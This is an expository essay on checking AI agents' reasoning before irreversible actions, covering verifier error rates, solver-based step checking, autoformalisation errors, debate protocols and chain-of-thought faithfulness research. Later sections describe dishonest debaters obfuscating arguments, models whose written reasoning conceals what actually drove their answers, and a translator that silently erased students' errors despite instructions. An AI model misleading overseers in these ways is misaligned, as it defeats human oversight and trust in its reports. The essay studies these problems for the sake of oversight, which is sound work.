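Let m be the chance that the checker misses a faulty step. An argument with a single faulty step gets through with probability at most m, however long it is. But longer arguments usually contain more mistakes. If the agent gets 99% of its steps right and repairs every fault the checker catches, a checker with m = 10% still leaves at least one fault in about 18% of 200-step arguments. To keep that share below 5%, the checker must miss no more than about 2.6% of faulty steps.

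Making a checker stricter lowers its miss rate m but raises its false-alarm rate f, so adjusting strictness cannot reduce both. Combining several checkers might. Suppose three ordinary checkers, each with f = 1% and m = 10%, judge each step by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 3f² − 2f³, about 0.03%, and the miss rate falls to 2.8%, which is close to both limits.

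### Why asking again helps so little

A majority vote of three checkers only works if they make different mistakes. Suppose half of each checker's false alarms come from something in the step itself, such as unusual notation that misleads all three. The majority then still flags about 0.5% of good steps, and a correct 200-step argument has a 64% chance of rejection. Checkers can also miss the same error. If three engineers all read "only if" as "if and only if", their three approvals of the S7 argument are no better evidence than one.

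Running the same model again mostly repeats its mistakes. Ling, Fang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 check simple arithmetic problems, voting ten times on each step instead of once. The share of faulty arguments it caught rose from 38% to 40%. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare successful and failed attempts at the same computer task. Averaging sixteen evaluations raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. If its mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of fifteen evaluations would have been right about 98% of the time.

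Different models share mistakes too. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues built a test of 200 proofs with labels derived from Lean. The four recent models they tested each labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs. All four mislabelled at least one step in the same 26 proofs, whereas independent mistakes at those rates would produce fewer than one such proof on average.

Some of the 26 may be mislabeled. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 examine 30 steps from their data labeled with the most common error, an unjustified assumption, and it judged 13 of them sound. But a company that relied on agreement among these four models would get no warning about any of the 26 that are real mistakes.

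Variety in what the checkers look for seems to help more than repetition. When Naik and colleagues used their best single prompt twelve times, it was less accurate and less consistent than the mixture of prompts. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt did no better than the ordinary prompt. For S7, having one checker look for a counterexample and another list the approvals a deletion needs would probably be more useful than repeating either check.

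### Learning a checker when mistakes have different costs

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, study how to train a checker whose two kinds of mistakes do different amounts of harm. They call approving a faulty step a soundness mistake and rejecting a good one a completeness mistake. A soundness mistake may lose a company a server, while the agent can try again after a completeness mistake.

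In their model, one of n candidate checkers always agrees with a human expert, but the learner doesn't know which. The learner receives arguments one at a time, in whatever order is worst for it, and either names the first faulty step or passes the argument. The expert then gives the right answer, and the learner drops every candidate that disagrees with it.

If approving a faulty step and rejecting a sound one count equally, the learner can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,024 candidates the learner makes at most ten mistakes. A learner that must never approve a faulty step has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate would reject it. Each wrong rejection may eliminate only one candidate, so in the worst case this learner makes 1,023 mistakes before it is reliable.

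Balcan and colleagues fill in the range between these extremes by letting the learner make up to k soundness mistakes. The total number of mistakes it has to make is then at most the largest m for which

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ n

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For 1,024 candidates, this gives 1,023 mistakes when k = 0, 44 when k = 1 and 18 when k = 2. So permitting a single missed error can save the learner from hundreds of false alarms. The exact number depends on the set of candidates, and the paper defines a quantity, the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension, that equals it in every case. The paper also solves a version where each kind of mistake has a price and the learner minimises the total cost.

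A company would not want the one permitted mistake to be deleting S7. It could first train the checker on old or invented requests, where nobody carries out the decision, so that the checker becomes stricter before it handles live requests.

The same paper shows that a good checker can make a weak reasoner much more reliable. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each next step right, it completes a 20-step argument correctly about once in a million attempts. If a perfect checker lets it try each step up to ten times, it completes the argument about 98% of the time. With a learned checker, the rate of wrong arguments depends on the rate of soundness mistakes, which is a reason to keep that rate especially low.

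These results assume that one of the candidates matches the expert, and that the expert can judge every step from the problem and the steps before it. The ProcessBench annotators often could not agree on where an argument first went wrong, so human experts would be less reliable than the one in the theory.

### When to pay for a better check

A company can also use a cheap checker for most steps and have an engineer check the doubtful ones. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out when to use the costly check. The cheap checker gives each answer or step a score w between 0 and 1. Based on that score, the system accepts the answer or step, rejects it, or asks for the costly check, whose verdict the theory treats as correct.

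Suppose first that the checker is calibrated, so that 80% of the steps it scores at 0.8 are correct. Let the engineer's time count as a loss of 1, a wrong acceptance as a loss of A and a wrong rejection as a loss of R. For a step with score w, the expected loss is A(1 − w) for accepting, Rw for rejecting and 1 for asking the engineer. The best policy chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. This gives two thresholds, and the system rejects steps that score below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one and asks about those in between.

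Suppose wrongly accepting a step is 1,000 times as bad as calling the engineer to review it, and wrongly rejecting one is 10 times as bad. The system should then reject a step if its estimated probability of being correct is below 0.1, accept it if the probability is above 0.999, and call the engineer otherwise. The checker saves time on approvals only if it can reach more than 99.9% confidence and that confidence is justified.

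As well as calibration, a checker needs what Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, meaning that its scores are often close to 0 or 1. If 70% of all steps are correct, a checker that scores every step 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the faulty ones.

Real checkers may be badly calibrated, so the researchers also give a method that doesn't assume calibration. It adjusts the two thresholds whenever the costly check supplies an answer. It also occasionally sends a case for review when the checker is confident, because misplaced confidence would otherwise go undetected. The company sets limits on the share of wrong steps accepted and the share of correct steps rejected, and the method stays within both, apart from a margin that depends on how many cases it has processed. In tests on mathematics and puzzles, the method was nearly as reliable as using the costly check on every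 case, but used it far less often.

The guarantee limits the error rate over a long series of decisions. A system that wrongly accepts 1% of faulty steps meets a 1% target even if one of those steps erases the company's only backup. It would be safer to send every deletion to the engineer and rely on the checker only for actions that somebody can undo.

### When no single step looks wrong

In the cases discussed so far, a good enough checker who looked at the faulty step would recognise it. This isn't true of the obfuscated arguments that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. Such an argument has so many parts, each of them plausible, that even an expert who knows the conclusion is false can't say which part is wrong.

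Suppose someone claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime. They divide its possible factors into a million ranges and assert, for each range, that it contains no factor. If all million assertions are true, the number is prime, so the final step is valid. But the number is the product of two enormous primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, without revealing a factor. You then know that at least one assertion is false. But any one you pick to examine is almost certainly true, and to find a false one you would have to factor the number, which may be beyond any computer.

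Barnes and Christiano were working on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In the recursive form, one debater divides a claim into smaller ones, the other chooses one to attack, and they repeat this until a claim is small enough for the judge to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that a dishonest debater can divide an easy question into hard subclaims, and an honest opponent then loses because it can't find the flaw. The judge can't just accept a complaint that there must be a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest debater could say that about any long argument.

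In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to locate the error. The prover, Alice, still divides the claim into subclaims, but the estimator, Bob, only gives a probability for each one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

In the factoring example, Bob can say that each range has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the number's smallest factor. The factor lies in exactly one range, so these chances add up to certainty that the number isn't prime. Alice can choose a range without a factor and correctly say that Bob overestimated the chance for that range, but he was off by only one in a million, so she gains almost nothing.

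The method requires a condition called stability, which roughly means that small errors in the estimator's probabilities must not change the conclusion. As *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the result, an honest prover with a stable argument can win with computing power comparable to a dishonest opponent's. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, but an honest prover may fail to establish a true one. An unstable argument therefore makes the agent less useful to the company, because the agent may be unable to justify an acceptable action.

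Long deductions are especially likely to be unstable. If a proof needs all of its 200 steps, and Bob gives each an independent 99% chance of being right, he gives the conclusion only a 13% chance. Alice would have to find an argument that still holds if a few steps are wrong, or reduce the doubt about each step almost to zero, as programs that check formal proofs are meant to do.

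## Can a logic solver check each step?

Writing a step in symbols and having a program check it can remove almost all doubt about whether the step is valid. A logic solver checks the step by searching for a counterexample, and the step is valid if none exists.

### Looking for a counterexample

Let Φ stand for the premises of a step and q for its conclusion. The solver adds not-q to Φ and tests whether all these statements can be true together. Φ entails q exactly when they cannot, that is, when the set is unsatisfiable. This method is called refutation.

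The agent's step about S7 goes from D → B and B to D. In SMT-LIB, a standard language for such problems, the check looks like this:

```
(declare-const D Bool)    ; the agent may delete S7
(declare-const B Bool)    ; S7 has a backup
(assert (=> D B))         ; the company's rule
(assert B)                ; the register
(assert (not D))          ; the conclusion, denied
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

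The solver returns "sat", for satisfiable, with the counterexample D = false, B = true. This means that S7 has a backup but the agent isn't allowed to delete S7. An engineer who sees this can ask why deletion would be forbidden despite the backup, and may think of finance, although the input doesn't mention it.

Two letters have four combinations of true and false, and forty have about a trillion. Solvers skip most of them by working out what each choice implies for the other letters, but a hard problem can still exceed the time limit. The simplest solvers handle only true and false. SMT solvers also handle numbers and other objects, so a rule can require a backup less than thirty days old.

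The fuller rule is D → (B ∧ F), where F means that finance has released S7. If finance hasn't released it, ¬F is also a premise. To check the conclusion ¬D, the solver adds D to the premises. The rule then gives F, which contradicts ¬F, so the solver returns "unsat" and the step is valid.

The solver can also add the conclusion itself to the premises to check whether they rule it out. In the original S7 step they don't, since D and B can both be true, so the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. The solver should also test the premises alone, because if they contradict each other, no counterexample can exist and every conclusion passes.

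None of these tests protects against a bad translation. If the translator reads "only if" in the company's rule as "if" and writes B → D, the solver receives B → D, B and ¬D. It correctly returns "unsat" for these formulas, and the agent's bad step passes. A language model that misreads the rule while reasoning may well misread it again while translating, so the same mistake can both produce the bad step and get it approved.

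### Checking while the model reasons

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks each step before the model goes on to the next. The model writes every step in three parts. The context lists the given premises and earlier conclusions that the step uses, the explanation adds background knowledge such as "a father is a parent", and the conclusion is the new claim. The instructions limit the explanation to links of meaning, such as synonyms and definitions, and forbid using it to fill gaps in the logic.

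GPT-4o-mini translates the parts into SMT-LIB, and a solver called Z3 tests whether the context and explanation entail the conclusion. The step then gets a score, the Solver-based Backtracking Reward:

SBR = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the given text, any added background knowledge is acceptable, and the premises are consistent with one another. Otherwise it is 0. GPT-4o-mini also judges fidelity. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows from the premises, and 0 if they contradict it or repeated attempts at translation fail. An undecided step gets partial credit, α, because it may be correct but too hard for the solver.

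The model may continue if the step scores at least 0.8 and the average score so far is at least 0.5. Otherwise the system backtracks by discarding the step, telling the model what failed and having it try again from the last accepted step. If two attempts fail, the system accepts the best-scoring candidate anyway so that the model can finish.

The S7 step could pass under these rules. Its premises neither prove nor contradict its conclusion, so it seems to count as undecided, even though the solver has a counterexample. If λ is 0.5 and fidelity is 1, the step scores 0.5 + 0.5α, which reaches 0.8 when α is 0.6 or more. A company would do better to give 0 to any step with a counterexample, and to stop the agent after two failures instead of accepting the best failed attempt.

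Hu and colleagues tested seven models, all small or now old, on eight sets of questions. The share of questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly with every step verified rose from 21.51% to 46.61%. Some of this rise comes from the method itself, because the system makes the model rewrite steps that fail a check and then counts how many pass the same check. The share of correct answers, whether or not the steps were verified, is a more independent measure, and it rose from 70.68% to 78.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Averaged over the seven models, the share of correct answers with every step verified rose by about 17 percentage points, and the share of correct answers overall rose by about 3.

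On LogiQA, a set of logic questions about short passages, GPT-4o-mini's share of unverified steps fell from 46% to 16%, but its answer accuracy also fell, from 61.93% to 54.55%. The percentages fit a test of 176 questions, which means 13 fewer correct answers, and chance may explain part of the drop. But a model can also make its steps easier to verify by making them less useful, for instance by restating a premise. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes a training method that guards against this by rewarding a step only if it is valid, consistent with the reasoning so far, and not already implied by the steps accepted before it.

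On questions about American tax law, LogicTrack raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 60% to 73%. It also reached 73% with the solver's score alone, and 71% with the fidelity score alone. Either check alone did nearly as well as both, which suggests that much of the gain comes from giving the model feedback and another try.

### Unverified steps

A step that does not pass the check may still be valid. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), which applies such checks to reasoning about computer programs, distinguishes invalid steps, where the checker disproves the entailment, from steps whose validity is still unknown because the check was inconclusive.

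Before an irreversible action, the agent should wait whether the solver finds a counterexample to a step or times out. After a counterexample, it should find another argument or give up, but a timeout might only mean that the step should be split in two. The difference also matters when judging a model, because a high rate of unverified steps may reflect a poor translator.

### What other systems guarantee

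Hu and colleagues' system requires the model to state its premises, whereas *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to look for missing ones. In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the chain of thought includes the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". This doesn't follow from the year of birth without a rule about ages, so the language model proposes that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. With that premise added, the step passes.

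VeriCoT labels a step ungrounded if it can't find premises that support it, contradictory if the established statements rule it out, and untranslatable if it can't put the step into symbols. The first two are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues write that the premise about ages would contradict a claim that Charlie is at most 15. The claim doesn't follow from that premise, but it is consistent with it, because a fourteen-year-old is both at most 18 and at most 15. To find a contradiction, the solver would also need a lower limit, such as that a person's age is at least the difference in years minus one.

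Given the S7 argument, VeriCoT would look for a premise that makes the conclusion follow. The obvious candidate is "The agent may delete any payment server that has a backup." This premise makes the step valid, so catching the error depends on rejecting the premise. VeriCoT can have a second language model compare it with the source, but that model would have to distinguish "if" from "only if". The solver guarantees only that the translated conclusion follows from the listed premises. The check is still useful because an engineer can read the assumption the agent was making.

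*LogicReward* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) uses a check of this kind to score training examples, but a high score guarantees less. A program called Isabelle tests whether each inference follows. A separate score measures how similar the step's premises are to the given ones, so a premise might differ in one crucial word and still score well. When Isabelle can't read a translation, the method uses the model's own confidence instead. A step that copies its premises exactly but draws an invalid conclusion gets half the maximum score.

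Xu and colleagues also examined 300 cases to see why Isabelle rejected steps. Some steps were invalid, while others looked valid but relied on an unstated assumption. They therefore have a model revise the added assumptions in some rejected answers until Isabelle accepts the step or the attempts run out. This can fill in a premise that a good argument left out, but the model can also add a false premise that makes Isabelle accept a bad argument.

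*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers the weakest guarantee. Its system works on puzzles such as finding out who owns the cat. The language model outputs one claim at a time, and a program keeps a grid of the remaining possibilities. The program rejects a claim, such as "Alice owns the cat", only if the claim conflicts with what the program has already accepted. Otherwise it crosses the cat off everyone else's list and fills in whatever is now forced. An unsupported guess can therefore pass. The claim that the agent may delete S7 would also pass, because nothing rules it out.

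Claude Haiku solved none of the researchers' fourteen puzzles with an ordinary chain of thought, twelve with this checker, and all fourteen when the program also suggested which unknown to work on next. In a further test, it solved every puzzle with suggestions alone and 72% with checking alone. The tests are tiny, but on these puzzles the suggestions seem to have helped the model more than the checking did.

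### How large may a step be?

Solvers accept a valid step of any size, which was a problem for Arkoudas and Batzoglou in ProofGrid. For their hard combinatorial problems, a model writes a proof in which each line claims that a formula follows from earlier ones. A program confirms that the earlier formulas are available, then checks the claim by refutation. Before the researchers set a limit, OpenAI's models tried to submit a single line deriving the goal from all the premises. Such a line is valid whenever the goal is provable, but it leaves all the reasoning to the solver and doesn't show a reader why the goal is true.

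The researchers therefore allow a claim to follow from at most five earlier formulas. They compare this to how mathematicians write proofs, seldom naming a rule of inference and usually just stating that a claim follows from earlier results. Readers check each step themselves, so it has to be small enough for them to manage. Under this rule, the seven-line derivation about S7 shrinks to one line, which concludes ¬D from D → (B ∧ F) and ¬F. Most engineers would find that easier to read.

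One of the easier problems gives the fact A1 and a series of rules leading from A1 to A8. Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, needlessly began its proof by assuming that A8 is false, and the proof had sixteen intermediate results. GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 all found the same eight-line proof, which derives A2, then A3, and so on. A solver would pass either proof, but a person would much rather check the eight-line proof.

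Counting formulas is a crude way to measure how hard a step is to follow, because even five formulas can be very long. A model could also join five premises into one formula, join that to four more, and repeat this until it can derive the goal from a single huge premise. Arkoudas and Batzoglou have not seen a model do this, but they suggest limiting the number of joined parts as well. For a company's deletion rules, it might be simpler to have an engineer reject any step that takes too long to understand.

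### Proof assistants

A solver searches for an answer by itself. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, can help with the search, but its main job is to check a proof that a person or a model supplies. In Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every part of it obeys fixed rules. Proof assistants take more work to use, but they let users state almost anything in mathematics, including claims about infinitely many numbers that no solver could settle.

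A statement may be true even if nobody finds a proof. Showing that it is false requires a proof of its negation, and the search for either proof can fail. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) explain in *FaithformBench* that translators into Lean normally produce only a statement, with the word "sorry" where the proof should be. If Lean accepts such a file, the statement is well formed, but it may still be false or have little to do with the original sentence.

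### Errors in translation

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language that a program can check. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes translations that fail to run from those that run but have the wrong meaning. The second kind is more serious because it can lead the solver to approve a bad argument.

Small slips in the formulas are enough to make the check give a wrong result. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that a solver treats "like" and "likes" as unrelated words. If one formula about S7 uses "has_backup" and another uses "backed_up", a valid step will fail. The same paper mentions invented premises, which can make an invalid step pass.

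*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a subtler example from calculus. Under certain conditions, a function has a highest point, so some point is at least as high as every other. If a translator reverses the order of "some" and "every", the formula means that for every point there is some point at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. In the paper's pilot study, 19% of a leading translator's statements in graduate-level analysis had changed meaning in some way.

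In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), reviewers looked at 145 rejected Lean statements from seven translation systems and classified 132 as real translation errors. Many of the errors were obvious, such as statements that were true whatever the facts or that had conditions nothing could satisfy.

These figures are mostly for correct sentences, but checking reasoning also requires knowing what happens to incorrect ones. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that experts had judged free of errors, and used GPT-5.2 to make each step invalid with a small change. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each result. The researchers call it a silent correction when a system translates a faulty step into a provable statement.

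One of their faulty steps involved a number x with 3ˣ = 5. A translator called Kimina declared x to be a natural number, although it had correctly used a real number for the original step. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the premises were contradictory and the faulty step passed because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises.

All four specialised translators often made silent corrections. Goedel, the best of them on correct steps, made the most on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect that its training is the cause, because such systems learn to produce statements that Lean can prove. When the researchers introduced errors with a simple program instead of GPT-5.2, the share that Goedel turned into provable statements rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points on those three sets. These errors were probably easier to spot and therefore to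 repair. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other two general-purpose models made fewer silent corrections than any of the specialised systems.

In *LeanSide* (2026), a study of students' proofs, experts judged that the system's translations into Lean had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (under 2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In twelve cases, the student had made a slip such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't fit. Lean rejected statements containing these slips, so the system kept revising the translation until Lean accepted it, which removed the student's error. It did this despite instructions to keep the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

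Suppose a perfect solver misses exactly those 19% of faulty steps, and an agent gets 99% of its steps right and repairs every fault the solver finds. About 83% of its hundred-step chains would then be free of errors, compared with 37% without a checker. That is a large improvement, but about one chain in six would still contain a mistake even though every step had passed the solver's check.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) proposes a test of the translation into symbols. A system translates a sentence into symbols, back into ordinary language, and then into symbols again. A solver checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This should catch careless slips, but a consistent misreading can survive. If the first translation of the company's rule is B → D, the sentence that comes back is "If S7 has a backup, the agent may delete it", which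 correctly becomes B → D again, so the two formal versions match even though both are wrong. The paper also compares the original sentence with the one that comes back, which has a better chance of exposing the mistake.

A company can avoid much of the problem by having people translate its deletion rules into logic once and test the translation on known cases. The agent would then submit only the server's name, and other software would look up the facts. This is practical when the rules are few and seldom change, but it doesn't help with a chain of thought that can be about anything.

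### True premises and hidden assumptions

The solver takes the premises as given, so even with a perfect translation, an out-of-date register can lead to a disastrous deletion. The company should therefore set B by restoring a file from the backup, not by copying the register.

Some assumptions never appear among the premises. In the argument about S7, one is that the machine called S7 in the register is the one the command will delete. Another is that the backup is stored somewhere the command won't reach, which was false at PocketOS. A solver can reveal a missing assumption when the conclusion doesn't follow without it. But the conclusion here, that the agent *may* delete S7, follows from the company's rules whether or not the backup survives. To expose the danger, someone would have to give the solver a different conclusion to prove, that the company will still have its data after the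 deletion.

### Rules with exceptions

In the ordinary logic that these solvers use, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but in much practical reasoning it can. Suppose the company adopts the rule that the agent may delete a server that has a backup and a release from finance, or (B ∧ F) → D. S7 has both, so D follows. Then a court orders the company to preserve everything on S7. A lawyer would withdraw the conclusion, but D still follows in the solver's logic because the original premises remain.

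Adding the rule "If a court order covers S7, the agent may not delete it" makes things worse, because the premises now imply both D and ¬D, so the solver accepts every conclusion. Checking the premises for consistency would catch this. The proper fix is to rewrite the first rule so that it applies only when there is no court order. But then the agent has to establish that there is none, and the company has to think of every other exception.

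Statutes are full of conditions and exceptions, but lawyers have at least written many of them down. In medicine, "This drug lowers blood pressure" usually means that it does so in most patients, or on average. If a translator turns that into a rule about all patients, the solver will accept a prediction that the drug will lower blood pressure in a patient for whom it doesn't work.

Statements about "most" cases are also hard to combine. Suppose that 90% of a company's payment servers run Linux, and that its staff can safely restart 90% of its Linux machines. It doesn't follow that they can safely restart most of the payment servers. If payment servers are only a small part of the Linux machines, all the payment servers that run Linux could be among the 10% that staff can't safely restart. The inference would be valid with "all" in place of "90%". An SMT solver can find the counterexample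 only if the translation keeps the percentages.

Causal claims are also difficult to check because they depend on assumptions. A trial may show that patients who took a drug did better than similar patients who didn't. To conclude that the drug will help the next patient, a doctor has to assume that this patient resembles those in the trial in the ways that matter. Once someone writes the assumption down, the solver can confirm that the conclusion follows. Deciding whether the assumption is reasonable requires medical judgment and is usually harder.

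### How much reasoning is deductive?

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on artificial puzzles with stated rules, biomedical questions with research abstracts, and tax law. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reasoning. The last column below is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Questions | Chains that passed (%) | Right answers among those that passed (%) | Right answers among those that failed (%) |
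|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial puzzles | 45.2 | 94.1 | 61 |
| Biomedicine | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80 |
| Tax law | 15.2 | 87.0 | 79 |

On the puzzles, a pass is a strong sign that the answer is right. In biomedicine, a pass makes very little difference to how likely the answer is to be right, and in tax law not much more. About four in five of the chains that failed in those two fields still gave the right answer. Some of them probably reached it by bad reasoning, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

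One failed step fails a whole chain, so the low pass rates don't show that tax law is only 15% deductive. When Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on the same collection of tax-law questions, about 67% of its steps passed before any backtracking. At that rate, a five-step chain would pass only about 14% of the time if its steps were independent. Translation failures also count against a chain, whatever kind of reasoning it contains.

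VeriCoT's checks seem to depend heavily on the premises it adds. Without them, only 3.3% of chains passed on the puzzles, 2.9% in biomedicine and 0.6% in tax law. The puzzles state all their rules, yet their pass rate was almost as low as in biomedicine, so part of the drop must come from the method. But models, like people, also leave a great deal unsaid. When a language model judged the common-sense premises that the full system had added for tax law, it found about 84% acceptable, so roughly one in six was doubtful. A chain containing a doubtful premise could still pass the solver's checks.

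How much real reasoning counts as deductive therefore depends on which premises a checker will add. For the company's deletion rules, people can agree on most of the premises in advance, so a solver can do much of the checking. For a diagnosis, a solver can check whether the conclusion follows from the doctor's assumptions, but someone with medical knowledge still has to judge the assumptions.

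## Is the written reasoning what produced the answer?

Suppose a solver has verified that the agent's argument for deleting S7 is valid, and an engineer has confirmed every premise by restoring a file and calling finance. The argument is then sound, and this decision doesn't depend on what went on inside the agent. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof on the same basis, without having to know how Claude found it.

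People can seldom check an argument that thoroughly. They usually take some premises on trust, assume the agent has mentioned everything that matters, and expect it to treat the next server the same way. All three depend on the written reasoning being faithful, which checking its logic does not test.

### Reasons that come after the decision

A model processes the whole request before it writes the first word of its reasoning. If the request begins "Please get rid of S7", the activations may already favour deletion when the reasoning starts. The model then predicts text, and the most likely text leading to "I may delete S7" is an argument for deleting S7. A capable model will often find a good argument if one exists, so the argument can be valid even if it had no effect on the answer.

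Fazl Barez and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), give a more general reason for doubt. A network does many things at once across many components, but its text presents one step at a time, so even a good written account leaves out most of the computation. They also describe models that silently correct mistakes. In one case, a model gives the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, to calculate the perimeter. A reader would rightly reject the 16, but the final answer didn't depend on it.

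So the text can contain a fault that the computation doesn't, and vice versa. Researchers find out how often the two differ by changing something and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Planting a hint

In one common test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks again with a hint that points to an option it didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

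In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether a model's explanation mentions the hints that influenced its answer. Some hints were plain suggestions, and others were patterns, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The hints lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

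In one of their examples, the model was asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the bias, it explained that shooting from outside the eighteen-yard box is part of football, and answered yes. With the bias, it explained that "eighteen" probably meant a yard line in American football, and answered no. Someone who saw only the second explanation would take it for an ordinary mistake about sport.

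Those models are now outdated, and they had no training in long reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 with two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Their hints included a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Models sometimes change their answers for no reason, so the researchers corrected for switches the hint hadn't caused. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sums up the result as "less than 20% of the time", which fits many individual settings but is too low for the averages.

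*Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of the same question, describes an experiment in which three reasoning models, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were still substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. That experiment used only one kind of hint, a suggestion from the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how a model's thinking text and its final answer differ in whether they mention a hint. A company that keeps only its agent's final answers could therefore miss an admission in the thinking text.

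A planted hint is artificial, so Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without one. They asked models to compare the sizes or dates of two things, using separate questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and a consistent bias towards "yes" explains the two answers better than either argument does. *Lie to Me* describes unfaithfulness in such natural settings as frequent, but the rates ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

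Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did very well on one test and badly on the other, but the two tests measure different things. Careful reasoning tends to remove the mistake of answering yes to both questions, but a model can reason carefully and still let a professor's opinion decide its answer. A low score on the hint test also doesn't mean that the written steps are useless, because the hint may only have decided between two options that the steps had left open.

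The test's main weakness is that somebody has to know in advance which influence to look for. The company could give its agent the same facts about S7 with and without "Please get rid of" and see whether the decision changes, but it can't do this for every phrase in every request.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Other tests keep the question the same and change the reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran several of these on Claude models of the time for *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

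They first had the model write a complete chain of thought. In the truncation test, they cut the chain off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same after one sentence as after ten, the last nine probably made no difference. In the corruption test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. They also reworded the chain without changing its meaning, in case the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss. In another test, they replaced the chain with rows of dots, in case the model only needed more room to compute.

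The results depended heavily on the task. Cutting or corrupting the chain often changed the answers to algebra problems, but hardly ever to easy science questions. Rewording the chain did no harm and using dots in its place gave no benefit, which suggests that any benefit came from the chain's meaning. On most tasks, the larger models relied on their chains less than smaller ones did, presumably because they could answer more of the questions without them.

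For S7, the corruption test might change the second line of the chain to "S7 has no backup" and let the agent continue. If the agent now declines to delete the server, the line affects its decision. If it deletes the server anyway, it may have settled on deletion regardless of the backup, which is alarming, or it may have checked the register and ignored the false line, as a careful engineer would. One way to tell these apart is to change the register as well, so that no correct source remains. If the agent still deletes the server, its decision doesn't depend on the backup.

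Lanham's truncation test measures whether a model needs its chain of thought. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a 2026 study, instead injects errors to test whether a wrong chain constrains what the model writes next. A model that can answer a question without any reasoning might still follow a bad chain to a bad answer, or it might bypass the error. The study links this difference to task difficulty, with chains that are decorative on some tasks and load-bearing on others.

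These tests rerun the model under altered conditions and give a rate over many runs, so they cannot show in advance that a particular chain of reasoning is faithful. The paper also cites a result by Tanneru and colleagues (2024) that faithful reasoning is hard to guarantee in general.

### When the model needs the text

The strongest reply to the hint experiments is that the hints were too easy. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing out any reasoning, so its text may not show the hint's influence. In *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025), Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, changed the hints so that using them required a substantial calculation. The models then almost always wrote the calculation out, and a reader could see that they were using the hint.

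Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each word. A model with a hundred layers can therefore do very roughly a hundred steps in sequence before it has to write a result down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that any sufficiently long sequence of reasoning has to pass through the written chain.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, concludes in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that reading a model's chain of thought protects best against harms that require complex reasoning. Test results in *Monitoring Monitorability* are consistent with this. Reading the chain of thought caught more misbehaviour than watching the model's actions alone, and longer chains were typically easier to monitor.

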